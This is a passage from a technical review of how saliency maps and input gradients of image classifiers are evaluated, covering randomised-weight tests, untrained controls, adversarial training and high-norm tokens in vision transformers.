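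If the maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to

C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

The first factor has an absolute value of at most 1, so this expression is an upper bound on the score. Binder and colleagues proved that a map with a non-negative covariance never has a lower expected absolute score than an unrelated map. If both variances are 0.02, the bound is 0.0009/0.0409, or about 0.022. Identical maps score 1, so pure noise gets almost the best possible result.

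Noise can also hide a method's failure. Suppose a map consists of an outline with variance 0.01, which doesn't respond to the weights, and noise that differs between the two networks. Without the noise, the score is 1. Noise with variance 0.01 lowers it to 0.51, and noise with variance 0.04 lowers it to 0.21, although the outline is the same in both maps. Binder and colleagues concluded that the score mixes the effect of randomising the weights with the amount of noise in the maps, so it can't be used to rank methods.

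Other scores have the same weakness. The rank correlation of two unrelated maps is zero. If the maps also average zero and are each scaled to a mean square of 1, the mean squared difference between them is 2. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, which could result either from noise or from a method that depends strongly on the weights.

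The original test scaled each map by its extreme values, so a single pixel can change the result. If each map gains one outlier ten times as large as its previous maximum, all the other values shrink tenfold and their variance falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The bound for unrelated maps then rises from 0.022 to 0.69 in every window without the outlier. Binder and colleagues instead divided each map by the square root of its mean square, which depends less on single pixels.

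Smooth maps, by contrast, can look similar even when they are unrelated. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) attributes some of the similarity that remains after randomisation to Grad-CAM's low resolution. Cosine similarity is especially misleading for maps without negative values. If two such maps are unrelated and each has a standard deviation one fifth of its mean, their cosine similarity is 1/(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* reports this value for its built-in maps, even though the patch rankings before and after randomisation were negatively correlated.

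### The gap between randomisation and occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test. They used three trained networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average map values, one after another, and recorded how fast the predicted probability fell. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly.

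Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the randomised-weight test.

The conflict alone doesn't show which test is at fault. Guided backpropagation partly copies the image's edges, and blurring changes edges and texture much more than flat areas, so the method may pick the regions that blurring damages most, whether or not the network relies on them more than on others. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces implausible images and that the results depend on how the regions are replaced. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes more generally how faithfulness measures differ in which inputs they compare, how they assess the network's response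 and how they combine the results. The choice of measure therefore needs a justification.

### What should survive when the upper layers are random

Besides pointing to noise, Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should not change completely, because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained until the last steps. We can write such a network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the random upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the score can't respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel zero both before and after randomisation.

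To illustrate this, they kept the first 12 layers of a trained VGG-16, randomised the rest with five different seeds and made LRP maps. A lake surface, grass and skin stayed unimportant, while the outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed prominent. A map of the summed activations at layer 12, which doesn't involve the random layers, already gave little weight to the lake and the grass.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that a unit receives two equally large groups of positive activations, and that every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. The unit's new weights are normally distributed with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

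½ − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

Even when weak activations outnumber strong ones nine to one, the limit is only 0.09. So parts of the image that strongly activate the trained layers will usually dominate the random layers above them.

This reasoning applies to methods that multiply weights by activations, and Binder and colleagues prove the property it requires for gradient times input and one version of LRP. It does not apply to the plain gradient, because the derivative of wx with respect to x is w, however large x is. So the plain gradient can change more than these methods do without being less faithful.

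Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their earlier values, and the LRP maps hardly changed. The part of the map that passed through the skip connection stayed practically the same, while the weaker part that passed through the random weights changed a lot.

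That experiment supports the argument for randomising one layer, but the cascading test is more drastic because it starts with the layer that outputs the class scores. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) found that randomising this layer alone reduced accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes. The trained features are still there, but they are no longer correctly connected to the classes. A faithful map should therefore still mark where the features respond, but no longer be specific to the original class.

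Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only for a yes-or-no decision on whether randomisation affects the map. To make the score more meaningful, they suggest either leaving out pixels to which the trained lower layers don't respond or removing the part of the map that passes through skip connections. Both methods need to be adapted to the architecture, which takes away the original test's main convenience.

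### A shared grid can go unnoticed

Even a yes-or-no test says little about where a visible pattern comes from. Suppose that a strided layer gives two gradients the same grid of magnitudes, mᵢ, but that the signs are random and independent:

Aᵢ = sᵢmᵢ and Bᵢ = tᵢmᵢ, where sᵢ and tᵢ are +1 or −1 with equal probability

The expected product at each pixel is mᵢ² · E[sᵢ] · E[tᵢ] = 0, so the expected signed correlation is zero. The absolute values are identical, so their correlation is 1. In a 224×224 map with the grid of a size-3, stride-2 layer, the signed correlation would typically be within 0.01 of zero. The method passes the signed test as well as pure noise would, but the two maps show the same checkerboard when only magnitudes are displayed.

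For methods that use random numbers, such as SmoothGrad, passing the test does not show that the map depends on the weights, because two runs on the same network already produce different maps.

Comparing absolute values reveals the grid in this constructed example, but the magnitudes of real gradients vary too, which is why the earlier example with normally distributed values gave a correlation of only about 0.09. Averaging each network's absolute gradients over 100 images before comparing the networks raises the expected correlation to about 0.91, provided the gradients for different images are independent. The averages can also be similar because photographs often have their subject in the middle, so it's best to average over all copies of the grid's repeating block as well.

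SSIM can also be misleading about grids because two maps with the same texture can get a very low score. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a fine black-and-white checkerboard with a copy whose colours were swapped, which is the same as shifting it by a pixel. The two are hard for a person to tell apart, but their SSIM is −0.996.

A pattern sometimes survives randomisation even though one of the scores indicates a large change. *Playing the Network Backward* applies the test to LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide an image into patches and estimate each patch's importance by hiding patches in different combinations. On VGG-16 and a vision transformer, the rank correlation was low after randomisation, but the similarity of edge directions remained at about 0.86 because the patches come from the image, so their borders stay in the same places whatever the weights are. On a fully randomised ResNet-50,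 both methods gave completely flat maps, and the similarity was set to zero by convention. Zero is the best possible score, but here it only reflects that the output no longer depended on the patches.

Comparing several random networks with each other provides a useful baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather-forecasting network, using integrated gradients and five random seeds. The maps of different random networks were always more similar to each other than to the trained network's maps, so the random networks shared some structure that training had changed. The maps had almost no spatial similarity to the input, so the shared structure more likely came from the layout than from direct copying of the input.

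### Smooth MPRT averages the noise away

Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs, which they named after the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), the other name for the randomised-weight test. Smooth MPRT removes noise from the maps before comparing them:

1. Make N copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Make a map of every copy with the trained network, and average the maps.
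3. Do the same with the randomised network.
4. Compute the SSIM of the two averages, and repeat as more layers become random.

Averaging N independent noise patterns divides their variance by N. In the earlier example, an unchanging outline with variance 0.01 and noise with variance 0.04 gave a score of 0.21. Averaging over 50 copies reduces the noise variance to 0.0008 and raises the score to 0.93, which makes it obvious that the map hardly responds to the weights.

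Hedström and colleagues tested seven explanation methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With 50 copies, the SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad but hardly changed for guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. One would expect this if noise had been helping the gradient-based methods. More than 50 copies made little further difference.

However, the largest gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise that this averaging can remove therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap. The rest must have other causes, probably including real differences in how the methods respond to the weights.

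Smooth MPRT requires many more maps than the original test, and the experimenter has to choose the noise level. It also evaluates a smoothed map instead of the one a user would see. For the plain gradient, this is nearly the same as testing SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad maps are already smoothed, so smoothing them again removes little noise.

Smooth MPRT doesn't separate architecture from learning either. Noise in the image doesn't move the grid, so averaging absolute gradients makes a shared grid clearer and can raise the score. A high score may therefore come from the grid or from outlines copied from the image. If the maps keep their signs, the grid can remain hidden, as in the example with random signs.

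### Efficient MPRT measures the rise in complexity

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into B bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is zero if all the values fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all bins. The test then randomises every layer and reports the relative rise,

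(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

For example, suppose a map has eight pixels and we use four bins. With the trained network, six pixels fall into one bin and two into another, so the entropy is 0.56. With the random network, two pixels fall into each bin, so the entropy is 1.39. The score is (1.39 − 0.56)/0.56 ≈ 1.47. Hedström and colleagues treat a larger rise as a sign of a more faithful method, because a random network's output is less informative and its explanation should be too.

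Efficient MPRT does not reward pure noise. Random maps have about the same entropy for the trained and randomised networks, so their score is close to zero. Hedström and colleagues included random maps in a comparison of ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with entropy computed over 100 bins. The random maps consistently ranked lower with Efficient MPRT than with the original test, although Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP fell slightly below them in some settings. No method was best on every task, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the gradient-based methods.

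Guided backpropagation's higher place in this new ranking doesn't show that it is a reliable explanation method. Its maps have a blanker background in a trained VGG-16 than in a random one, which puts more pixels into the same bin and lowers the entropy. The score may therefore rise because the early layers changed, even if the map still barely depends on the later layers that determine the class.

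The map's entropy before randomisation also limits the score. With 100 bins, entropy can't exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so a map that starts at 2 can score up to 1.3, while one that starts at 4 can score no more than 0.15. A gradient that is already noisy in the trained network is therefore at a disadvantage, even if randomisation changes it completely and even if the noise is a true property of the function.

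A histogram also ignores where the values are. If randomisation moves every highlighted pixel, the entropy stays the same and the method appears not to respond. If an outline stays in place while the flat areas around it fill with speckle, the entropy can rise and the method appears to respond well. The two maps with the same grid and random signs have nearly the same histogram, so they score about zero. The method therefore fails Efficient MPRT but passes under signed correlation, and neither result shows that the maps share a grid.

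### Randomising from the bottom up

Randomising a network from the bottom up, starting with the layers nearest the image, destroys the trained features that survive in the usual top-down order. Hedström and colleagues compared both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in either order, but the maps changed much faster from the bottom up. Every method did better in this order, and the differences between methods shrank, though their ranking changed only slightly. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, clearly responded to bottom-up randomisation.

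To find out why, they measured how much randomising one layer changed LRP maps of a middle layer and of the output. Randomising the first layer disrupted both maps. Randomising the last layer affected only the map of the output, and did so less strongly than randomising the first layer.

Randomising the layers from the bottom up answers the objection that a faithful map should partly survive, but it can hide a real failure. A guided backpropagation map changes once the first layer is random, even though it hardly depends on the layers that decide between classes. The original top-down order is still needed to find this weakness, and an experimenter who uses only one order should report which one.

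Checking class dependence directly avoids the question of order. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT and a test called Random Logit. Random Logit compares the maps for two classes in the same trained network. But it scores them with SSIM, and lower scores count as better, so noise can again improve the result.

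### How reliable the repaired tests are

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests themselves are. They made small changes to the images or weights, which should leave the scores and the ranking of methods almost the same, and then large changes, which should alter both. They combined the results into a reliability score between 0 and 1 for four sets of explanation methods on each of four combinations of network and dataset.

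| Test | Average reliability over the 16 settings | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0 |
| Smooth MPRT | 0.62 | 7 |
| Efficient MPRT | 0.65 | 9 |

The original test never scored best, but the repairs improved on it only slightly, and each did worse than the original in four settings. Many of the differences were within the variation between runs. The reliability score measures whether a test behaves consistently, not whether it can distinguish learned structure from the effects of the architecture.

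Recent work keeps the basic idea of the randomised-weight test but changes how much it relies on the test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test with a choice of similarity measures and includes averaging over noisy inputs as a variant. Zimmermann and Loho cite Binder and colleagues' criticism and use the test only alongside other evaluations. *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single measure of how well explanations align with their model, which is meant to replace separate perturbation tests. Such a measure could in principle answer the objection about partial survival, because how much a map should change depends on how much the model has changed.

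## Holding the architecture fixed and changing the training

The randomised-weight test compares two maps pixel by pixel, so it can miss a grid that both maps share. An untrained control instead compares a single number that expresses a finding about the gradient. The experimenter computes this number for the trained network and for several networks of the same architecture with random weights, then checks whether the trained value falls within the spread of the random ones.

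Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, provide an example, though not about gradients. They measured how much of a convolutional layer's input a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. This amount depends partly on the architecture, because a ReLU discards negative values and a layer with few outputs can't preserve all of its input. They therefore repeated the measurement with random weights in the layer and attributed the difference to learning. The size of this difference varied between architectures.

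### Choices that affect the result

The experimenter should choose which statistic to compare before looking at the untrained networks, because trying enough statistics will always turn up one that differs. The images and the explained output also have to be the same for the trained and untrained networks. The predicted class is a poor choice of output because an untrained network may predict the same class for almost every image. The score of the correct class works for both networks.

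Random weights can come from a fresh initialisation, which gives an untrained network, or from shuffling the trained weights within each layer. Shuffling keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement, so it tests whether the arrangement matters.

The two can give different grids. The variance calculation for strided layers assumed weights with mean zero, but trained weights may have a mean m that isn't zero, and shuffling preserves it. If every output of a kernel receives the same gradient, a pixel that feeds n outputs has a mean squared gradient proportional to

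nσ² + n²m²

where σ² is the variance of the weights. For m = 0, a pixel that feeds four outputs has twice the typical gradient of a pixel that feeds one. For m = σ, it has 3.2 times as much, so a shuffled network can have a stronger grid than a freshly initialised one.

The choice of what to shuffle also matters. At a stride of 2, the kernel (1, 2, 1) produces no grid in the input gradients when every output receives the same gradient. Shuffling its three weights moves the 2 to one end in two cases out of three, and the input gradients then alternate between 3 and 1. Exchanging whole kernels between channels keeps each kernel's shape, so the supposedly random network retains this learned cancellation of the grid.

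Batch normalisation needs particular care. It uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but stored averages afterwards. Suppose a trained layer has a stored mean of 5 and a stored standard deviation of 2, and random weights produce values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normalising with the stored averages gives a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Only values more than five standard deviations above the mean then pass through a ReLU, so the gradient is almost always zero.

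In a freshly initialised network, by contrast, the stored mean and variance usually start at 0 and 1, so normalisation leaves the values unchanged and the control in effect has no batch normalisation. If normalisation affects how fine-grained the gradient is, someone using this control could credit training with detail that normalisation produced. To fix this, one can pass a few batches of ordinary images through the random network and record the new means and variances without changing the weights. Spiridonov and colleagues re-estimated these statistics for each randomised layer in this way.

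The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence for an effect of training can be. If training had no effect on the value, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks when compared with n random draws. The chance that its value is the lowest is then 1/(n + 1), which is 0.09 for ten draws and reaches 0.05 at 19. Fewer draws are enough if the values roughly follow a normal distribution. A range that should contain the values of 95% of further untrained networks extends 3.0 standard deviations either side of the mean for five draws, 2.4 for ten and 2.1 for twenty. Untrained networks need no training time, so there is little reason to stop at three or five.

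Averaging over 1,000 images gives a precise value for one network, but a network with another seed may give a different value. Mehrpanah and colleagues believed that their results varied between random seeds because of the initial weights. Training more than one network is therefore worthwhile if resources allow, even when averaging over many images.

### Statistics for gradients

The Fourier spectrum describes how fine-grained a gradient is. A two-dimensional Fourier transform splits the gradient into waves of different frequencies and directions, and averaging the amplitude over all directions leaves one value per frequency. *Saliency strikes back* averages the resulting curves over 1,000 images and fits a straight line to the average. The steeper the line's downward slope, the less fine detail the gradients contain.

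Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the input gradient equals the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. The spectrum therefore shows how sensitive the output is to small changes in each spatial frequency of the image.

They use the share of the gradient's power at each frequency,

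Pₖ = (power at distance k from zero frequency) / (total power, leaving out frequency zero)

Studies can either sum or average the power over a ring of Fourier coefficients. A ring of radius k contains about 2πk coefficients, so for white noise the sum rises in proportion to k while the average stays flat. The same noisy gradient can therefore make a network look most sensitive to high frequencies if the power is summed, but equally sensitive to all frequencies if it is averaged. Either convention is safe for comparing a trained network with an untrained one, but values from studies with different conventions are not comparable.

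The spectrum can miss a grid completely. If the gradient's values have independent random signs, the expected power is the same at every frequency, however regular the pattern of their magnitudes. The grid needs its own statistic, the mean magnitude at each position within the repeating block:

M(a, b) = mean of |gᵢⱼ| over all pixels where i mod p = a and j mod p = b

Here p is the layer's stride, or the product of several strides when studying deeper layers. The list of layers predicts which positions should be strong, so a suitable measure is the mean magnitude at the predicted strong position divided by the mean magnitude at the predicted weak position. Without a grid, this ratio is 1.

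Picking the strongest and weakest positions after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast, especially for long periods. A 224×224 gradient has only 49 pixels at each of the 1,024 positions in a 32×32 block. Even if the gradient is pure noise, the largest of the 1,024 position means will typically be about twice the smallest. Averaging over 1,000 independent gradients reduces this false contrast to about 2%.

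### An invented example

In an invented example, a classifier starts with a size-3, stride-2 convolution, and its gradient shows a faint checkerboard. The pattern can be measured as the ratio of the mean gradient magnitude at pixels that feed four outputs to the mean at pixels that feed one. For random weights, the expected ratio is about 2.

The trained network has a ratio of 1.42. Ten freshly initialised networks, with re-estimated batch normalisation, give

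1.93, 2.04, 1.98, 2.11, 1.89, 2.02, 1.96, 2.07, 1.91, 2.09

Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation is 0.08, so 95% of further untrained networks should fall between 1.82 and 2.18. The trained value lies well below this range, as do the values from two more training runs, 1.38 and 1.47. Training has weakened the grid but not removed it, since the ratio is still above 1.

A ratio of 1.95 would have been typical of an untrained network, and the checkerboard in the trained network's map would then have been no evidence of learning, even if it looked striking.

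### High frequencies in trained and untrained ResNet50s

*Saliency strikes back* applies this kind of control to fine detail. It computes the slope of the gradient's spectrum at every layer of a ResNet50V2, from the prediction back towards the image. It compares a network trained on ImageNet, an untrained one, and one in which average-pooling replaces max-pooling and strided convolutions.

In the block of layers nearest the prediction, the gradient has no strong high-frequency pattern. A checkerboard appears after the gradient passes back through a downsampling step, and the fine detail increases towards the image. In the trained network, the slope jumps towards zero at each boundary between blocks and stays fairly stable within them. The untrained network's curve has a similar shape. With average-pooling, the slopes are clearly steeper at every layer, which means less fine detail.

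The jumps are weaker evidence than they look, because they occur exactly where the gradient maps change size, and the study warns that this difference in size makes slopes incomparable between blocks. For example, if the amplitude falls in a straight line from 1 at the lowest frequency to 0.2 at the highest, the slope is −0.029 on a 56×56 map, where the fall takes 28 frequency steps, and −0.014 on a 112×112 map, where it takes 56. The slope is closer to zero on the larger map even though the spectrum has the same shape.

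Comparing the three networks at the same layer avoids this problem and supports the study's conclusion that the fine detail is not a by-product of training. The full spectra also support this conclusion, since the gradients have more high-frequency power below max-pooling than below average-pooling. Even with average-pooling, the curves rise slightly at the highest frequencies. The study suggests that strides cause this, but the steps between the flat squares that average-pooling leaves could also contribute.

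A VGG16 gave similar results, with two differences. First, its convolutions smoothed the gradient within each block, as expected from stride-1 layers that spread each value over its neighbours. A ResNet's shortcuts carry part of the gradient past such layers, which may be why its slopes stayed level. Second, the untrained VGG16's gradient had slightly more fine detail than the trained one's, so ordinary training may have smoothed it a little.

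It is hard to say whether that small difference is real. The study compares each trained network with a single untrained one and plots the slopes without giving numerical values, so there is no measure of spread to compare the difference with. It also doesn't report retraining the average-pooling networks. If they kept the weights learned with max-pooling, the third curve describes a network that was never trained with its own pooling layers. The result establishes that an untrained network can produce this much fine detail, but it doesn't measure how much training changes that detail.

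### Adversarial training gives cleaner gradients

An untrained control covers only one alternative to ordinary training. Another is to train the same architecture differently, which can change the gradient much more than the ResNet50 curves suggest.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They trained some networks normally and others adversarially on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, using an unmodified ResNet-50 for the last. They plotted the gradient of the training loss, which combines the gradients of the class scores. It looked like noise for the normally trained networks, but followed edges and other features that people consider relevant for the adversarially trained ones. They clipped and rescaled the gradients for display but did not smooth them. The evidence consists of pictures, and they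 described the experiments as exploratory. They also credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar finding for networks trained with a penalty on the gradient.

The training objective suggests why this happens. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst perturbation δ that changes each pixel by at most ε. For small ε, the loss L is nearly linear, so the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

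max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Training therefore penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the limit applies to the length of δ rather than to each pixel, the penalty is the gradient's length, √Σᵢ(∂L/∂xᵢ)².

These penalties treat sparse gradients differently. The gradients (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have length 2, but their absolute values add up to 4 and 2, so only the per-pixel limit favours the second. The experiments in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* fit this prediction. They use Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the length and is 0 for the first gradient and 1 for the second. Sparsity rose with ε under the per-pixel limit, but it did not rise with a limit on overall length or with stronger weight decay.

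The same work trained five ResNet18s per setting on CIFAR-10 and found hardly any variation between seeds. Even a small ε, which left accuracy about as high as with normal training, gave sparser gradients with a smaller sum of absolute values. Pretrained ResNet50s on ImageNet showed the same trend. One of the measures used counts the gradient values below a fixed threshold, which would also rise if the whole gradient shrank without changing shape. Hoyer sparsity doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, so it is better evidence that the pattern changed.

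Bhusal and colleagues kept all training settings the same apart from the adversarial perturbations. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal magnitude and approaches 1 if a few pixels account for nearly all of the total magnitude.

| Dataset | Gini index, normal training | Gini index, adversarial training | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
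| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 90.9% | 80.5% |
| Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 96.3% | 70.8% |

Independent Gaussian noise would have a Gini index of 0.41, so the normally trained networks' gradients were only a little sparser than noise. The small change on Imagenette may be due to the weaker perturbations there, which were about 1/25 of the size used on the other datasets. Accuracy fell furthest on Imagenette, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the sparser gradients on the other two.

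Bhusal and colleagues also measured how much the gradient changes relative to the change in the network's outputs. Adversarial training made the gradients sparser, but by this measure it made them less stable on all three datasets. A map that looks cleaner is therefore not necessarily a better explanation in other ways.

### The same architecture can have very different spectra

Adversarial training also changes the gradient's spatial frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) suggested that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look meaningful because they are biased towards low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested this with ResNet50s on three datasets and found that adversarial training made the networks most sensitive to low frequencies on all of them.

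After normal training, however, sensitivity peaked at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, in the middle range on ImageNet, and at low frequencies on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the same size, so neither the ResNet50 layout nor the resolution can explain the difference between those two datasets. The training schedules differed too, but the data are the more likely cause, because training on noisy or blurred versions of CIFAR-10 also moved the sensitivity towards lower frequencies.

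*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports a similar dependence on the dataset. Adversarial training moved the gradients from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the gradients were already in the low to middle range, and adversarial training concentrated them further. The two accounts of ImageNet differ slightly, perhaps because summing power over rings gives more weight to higher frequencies.

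The most direct evidence comes from networks trained to have a particular spectrum. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for power outside a chosen frequency range. On 25 classes of ImageNet, this shifted a ResNet50's sensitivity to low, middle or high frequencies as intended. Accuracy was 84.4% for low, 86.2% for middle and 87.3% for high frequencies, compared with 84.6% for normal training. The same architecture therefore produced very different spectra at similar accuracy.

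The networks' behaviour changed along with their gradients. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all but the lowest frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, a normally trained ResNet50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%, while the accuracy of the network trained for low-frequency sensitivity fell only from 87.1% to 78.3%. So at least part of a gradient's spectrum reflects which frequencies the network learned to use.

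This limits what one can conclude from the untrained ResNet50. "Architecture-induced structure" can mean a pattern that exists before training or one that persists under any training. The fine detail in a ResNet50's gradient is architecture-induced in the first sense but not the second. An untrained control identifies what an architecture produces by default, but testing whether the pattern is unavoidable requires networks trained in other ways.

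The architecture still matters after training. Among networks trained normally on ImageNet, Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones.

### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Some artifacts appear only during training. A vision transformer represents each image patch by a list of numbers called a token, which it updates from layer to layer. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few tokens in large models develop a far larger norm, or vector length, than the rest. These high-norm tokens appear as bright spots in maps of the model's features and attention, often in plain areas of the background.

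Most of their analysis concerns DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In its largest model, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They emerged only after a third of training, and they appeared in the three largest of six model sizes.

Darcet and colleagues then tested what information the tokens hold. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. The high-norm tokens were better for recognising the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy and an ordinary one 17.1%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to take patches that contain little information and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

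Following one model through training is a stricter comparison than replacing its weights with random ones, because the architecture, initial weights and data all stay the same. The late appearance of the high-norm patch tokens is therefore strong evidence that training creates them. But whether training creates them also depends on the architecture. When Darcet and colleagues added extra tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained the models, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. The team could not fully determine which aspects of training cause the high-norm tokens.

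In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found that size isn't decisive either. Smaller models from two other families, DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, also had high-norm tokens, and a small OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger one. The attention maps of one DINOv2 model also had bright spots that did not correspond to high-norm tokens, so the two kinds of artifact need to be measured separately.

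The cut-off for high-norm tokens affects the comparison with an untrained network. In some of their experiments, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% of each model's tokens. That works for studying what these tokens contain, but it makes their number the same in trained and untrained networks. A fixed cut-off, such as a norm of 150, depends on the overall scale of the norms, which training can change. Measuring the share of tokens with a norm more than, say, five times the network's median avoids both problems.

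*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens in a trained model to a small set of neurons that add large values to them. Researchers can therefore add registers to the model without retraining it.

An artifact that emerges only during training can still depend on how the initial weights are arranged. *Procedural Core* (2026) proposes different starting weights for vision transformers. In models then trained on natural images, these weights reduced the share of high-norm tokens from 2.20% to 1.39%, and the largest share of attention these tokens received in any layer from 50.4% to 17.7%. The improvement remained after the weights that determine where attention goes were shuffled, and the study attributes much of the effect to the weights that determine what information attention passes on.

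These findings concern features and attention. Testing whether high-norm tokens also affect the input gradient would require its own statistic and control.

### Reading the three outcomes

Interpreting an untrained control requires comparing the trained value with the untrained ones, and comparing both with the value the statistic would have if there were no pattern, such as a ratio of 1 for the grid.

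A pattern does not need training if the statistic that measures it has a typical untrained value in the trained network, and both the trained and untrained values differ from the value expected without the pattern. The fine detail in ResNet50 gradients is roughly such a case. Such a pattern is not evidence of learning, though it is still a true property of the function if it appears in the plain gradient. A wide spread between seeds can also hide a real difference, so it helps to report the smallest change that the control could have detected. Gradients that match on one statistic can still differ in other ways. For example, two gradients with the same spectrum can highlight different objects.

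Training is necessary for patterns that appear only after it, such as high-norm tokens, but these patterns need not reflect anything about the correct labels. DINOv2 models, for example, learn without labels. For a classifier, the test with shuffled labels can help separate memorising from learning the real categories. The architecture may also be necessary, as the effect of registers shows. For grid patterns, when kernels overlap evenly, each random network can have its own grid, but the ratio at fixed positions averages about 1 over many networks. A trained network with a ratio of 1.3 is therefore unusual only if individual random networks rarely stray that far from 1.

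**The pattern may be present in both networks but altered**, as in the invented example. This is probably the most common result. A report of the finding should give both values and the direction and size of the change. The drop from 2.00 to 1.42 can't be split into an architectural share of 1.42 and a learned share of 0.58, because training changed the weights that produce the whole grid. If training removes a pattern entirely, its absence is the learned part.

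Copying a single trained property onto random weights can help explain a change caused by training. Spiridonov and colleagues did this with the singular vectors of a layer's weight matrix, which are the directions the layer responds to, and with the singular values, which set how strongly it responds to each. Copying the trained singular vectors made the input easier to reconstruct than with fully random weights in 11 of 13 models. Copying the trained singular values, or how often each unit is active, tended to make it harder. Opposing changes like these can cancel, so a trained network may match untrained ones on a statistic even though training has changed the network in several ways.

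## Holding the training fixed and changing the architecture

An untrained control can show that a pattern doesn't need training, but not which part of the architecture produces it. To find that part, an experimenter can replace one suspected component, train the new network the same way, and measure the same statistic on both networks. If the pattern disappears, the original network needed that component to produce it.

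Odena and colleagues kept the training fixed and replaced a discriminator's strided first convolution with an ordinary one, which almost removed the grid from the generator's images. *Saliency strikes back* describes a similar case, in which a ResNet50 lost fine detail after a switch to average-pooling, but it doesn't report retraining the network.

Retraining matters after a component is changed because the remaining weights are fitted to the old one. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) kept the weights of trained networks but ran every strided convolution except the first on four copies of its input, shifted by up to one pixel, and averaged the results. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.3% to 53.3% for a ResNet34 and from 76.2% to 73.0% for a ResNet50. If a pattern disappears from the gradient after a change like this, the damage to the network may be the reason.

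The data, training schedule and number of seeds should stay the same, and so should the number of weights if possible. A fixed blur is a convenient replacement because it has no weights to train.

### Why a blur before the stride removes the grid

Suppose a layer blurs a row of values x with the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 and then keeps every second value. If B is the matrix for the blur and S the matrix for the subsampling, the output is y = SBx. The chain rule gives the gradient at the input as

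∂score/∂x = BᵀSᵀ ∂score/∂y

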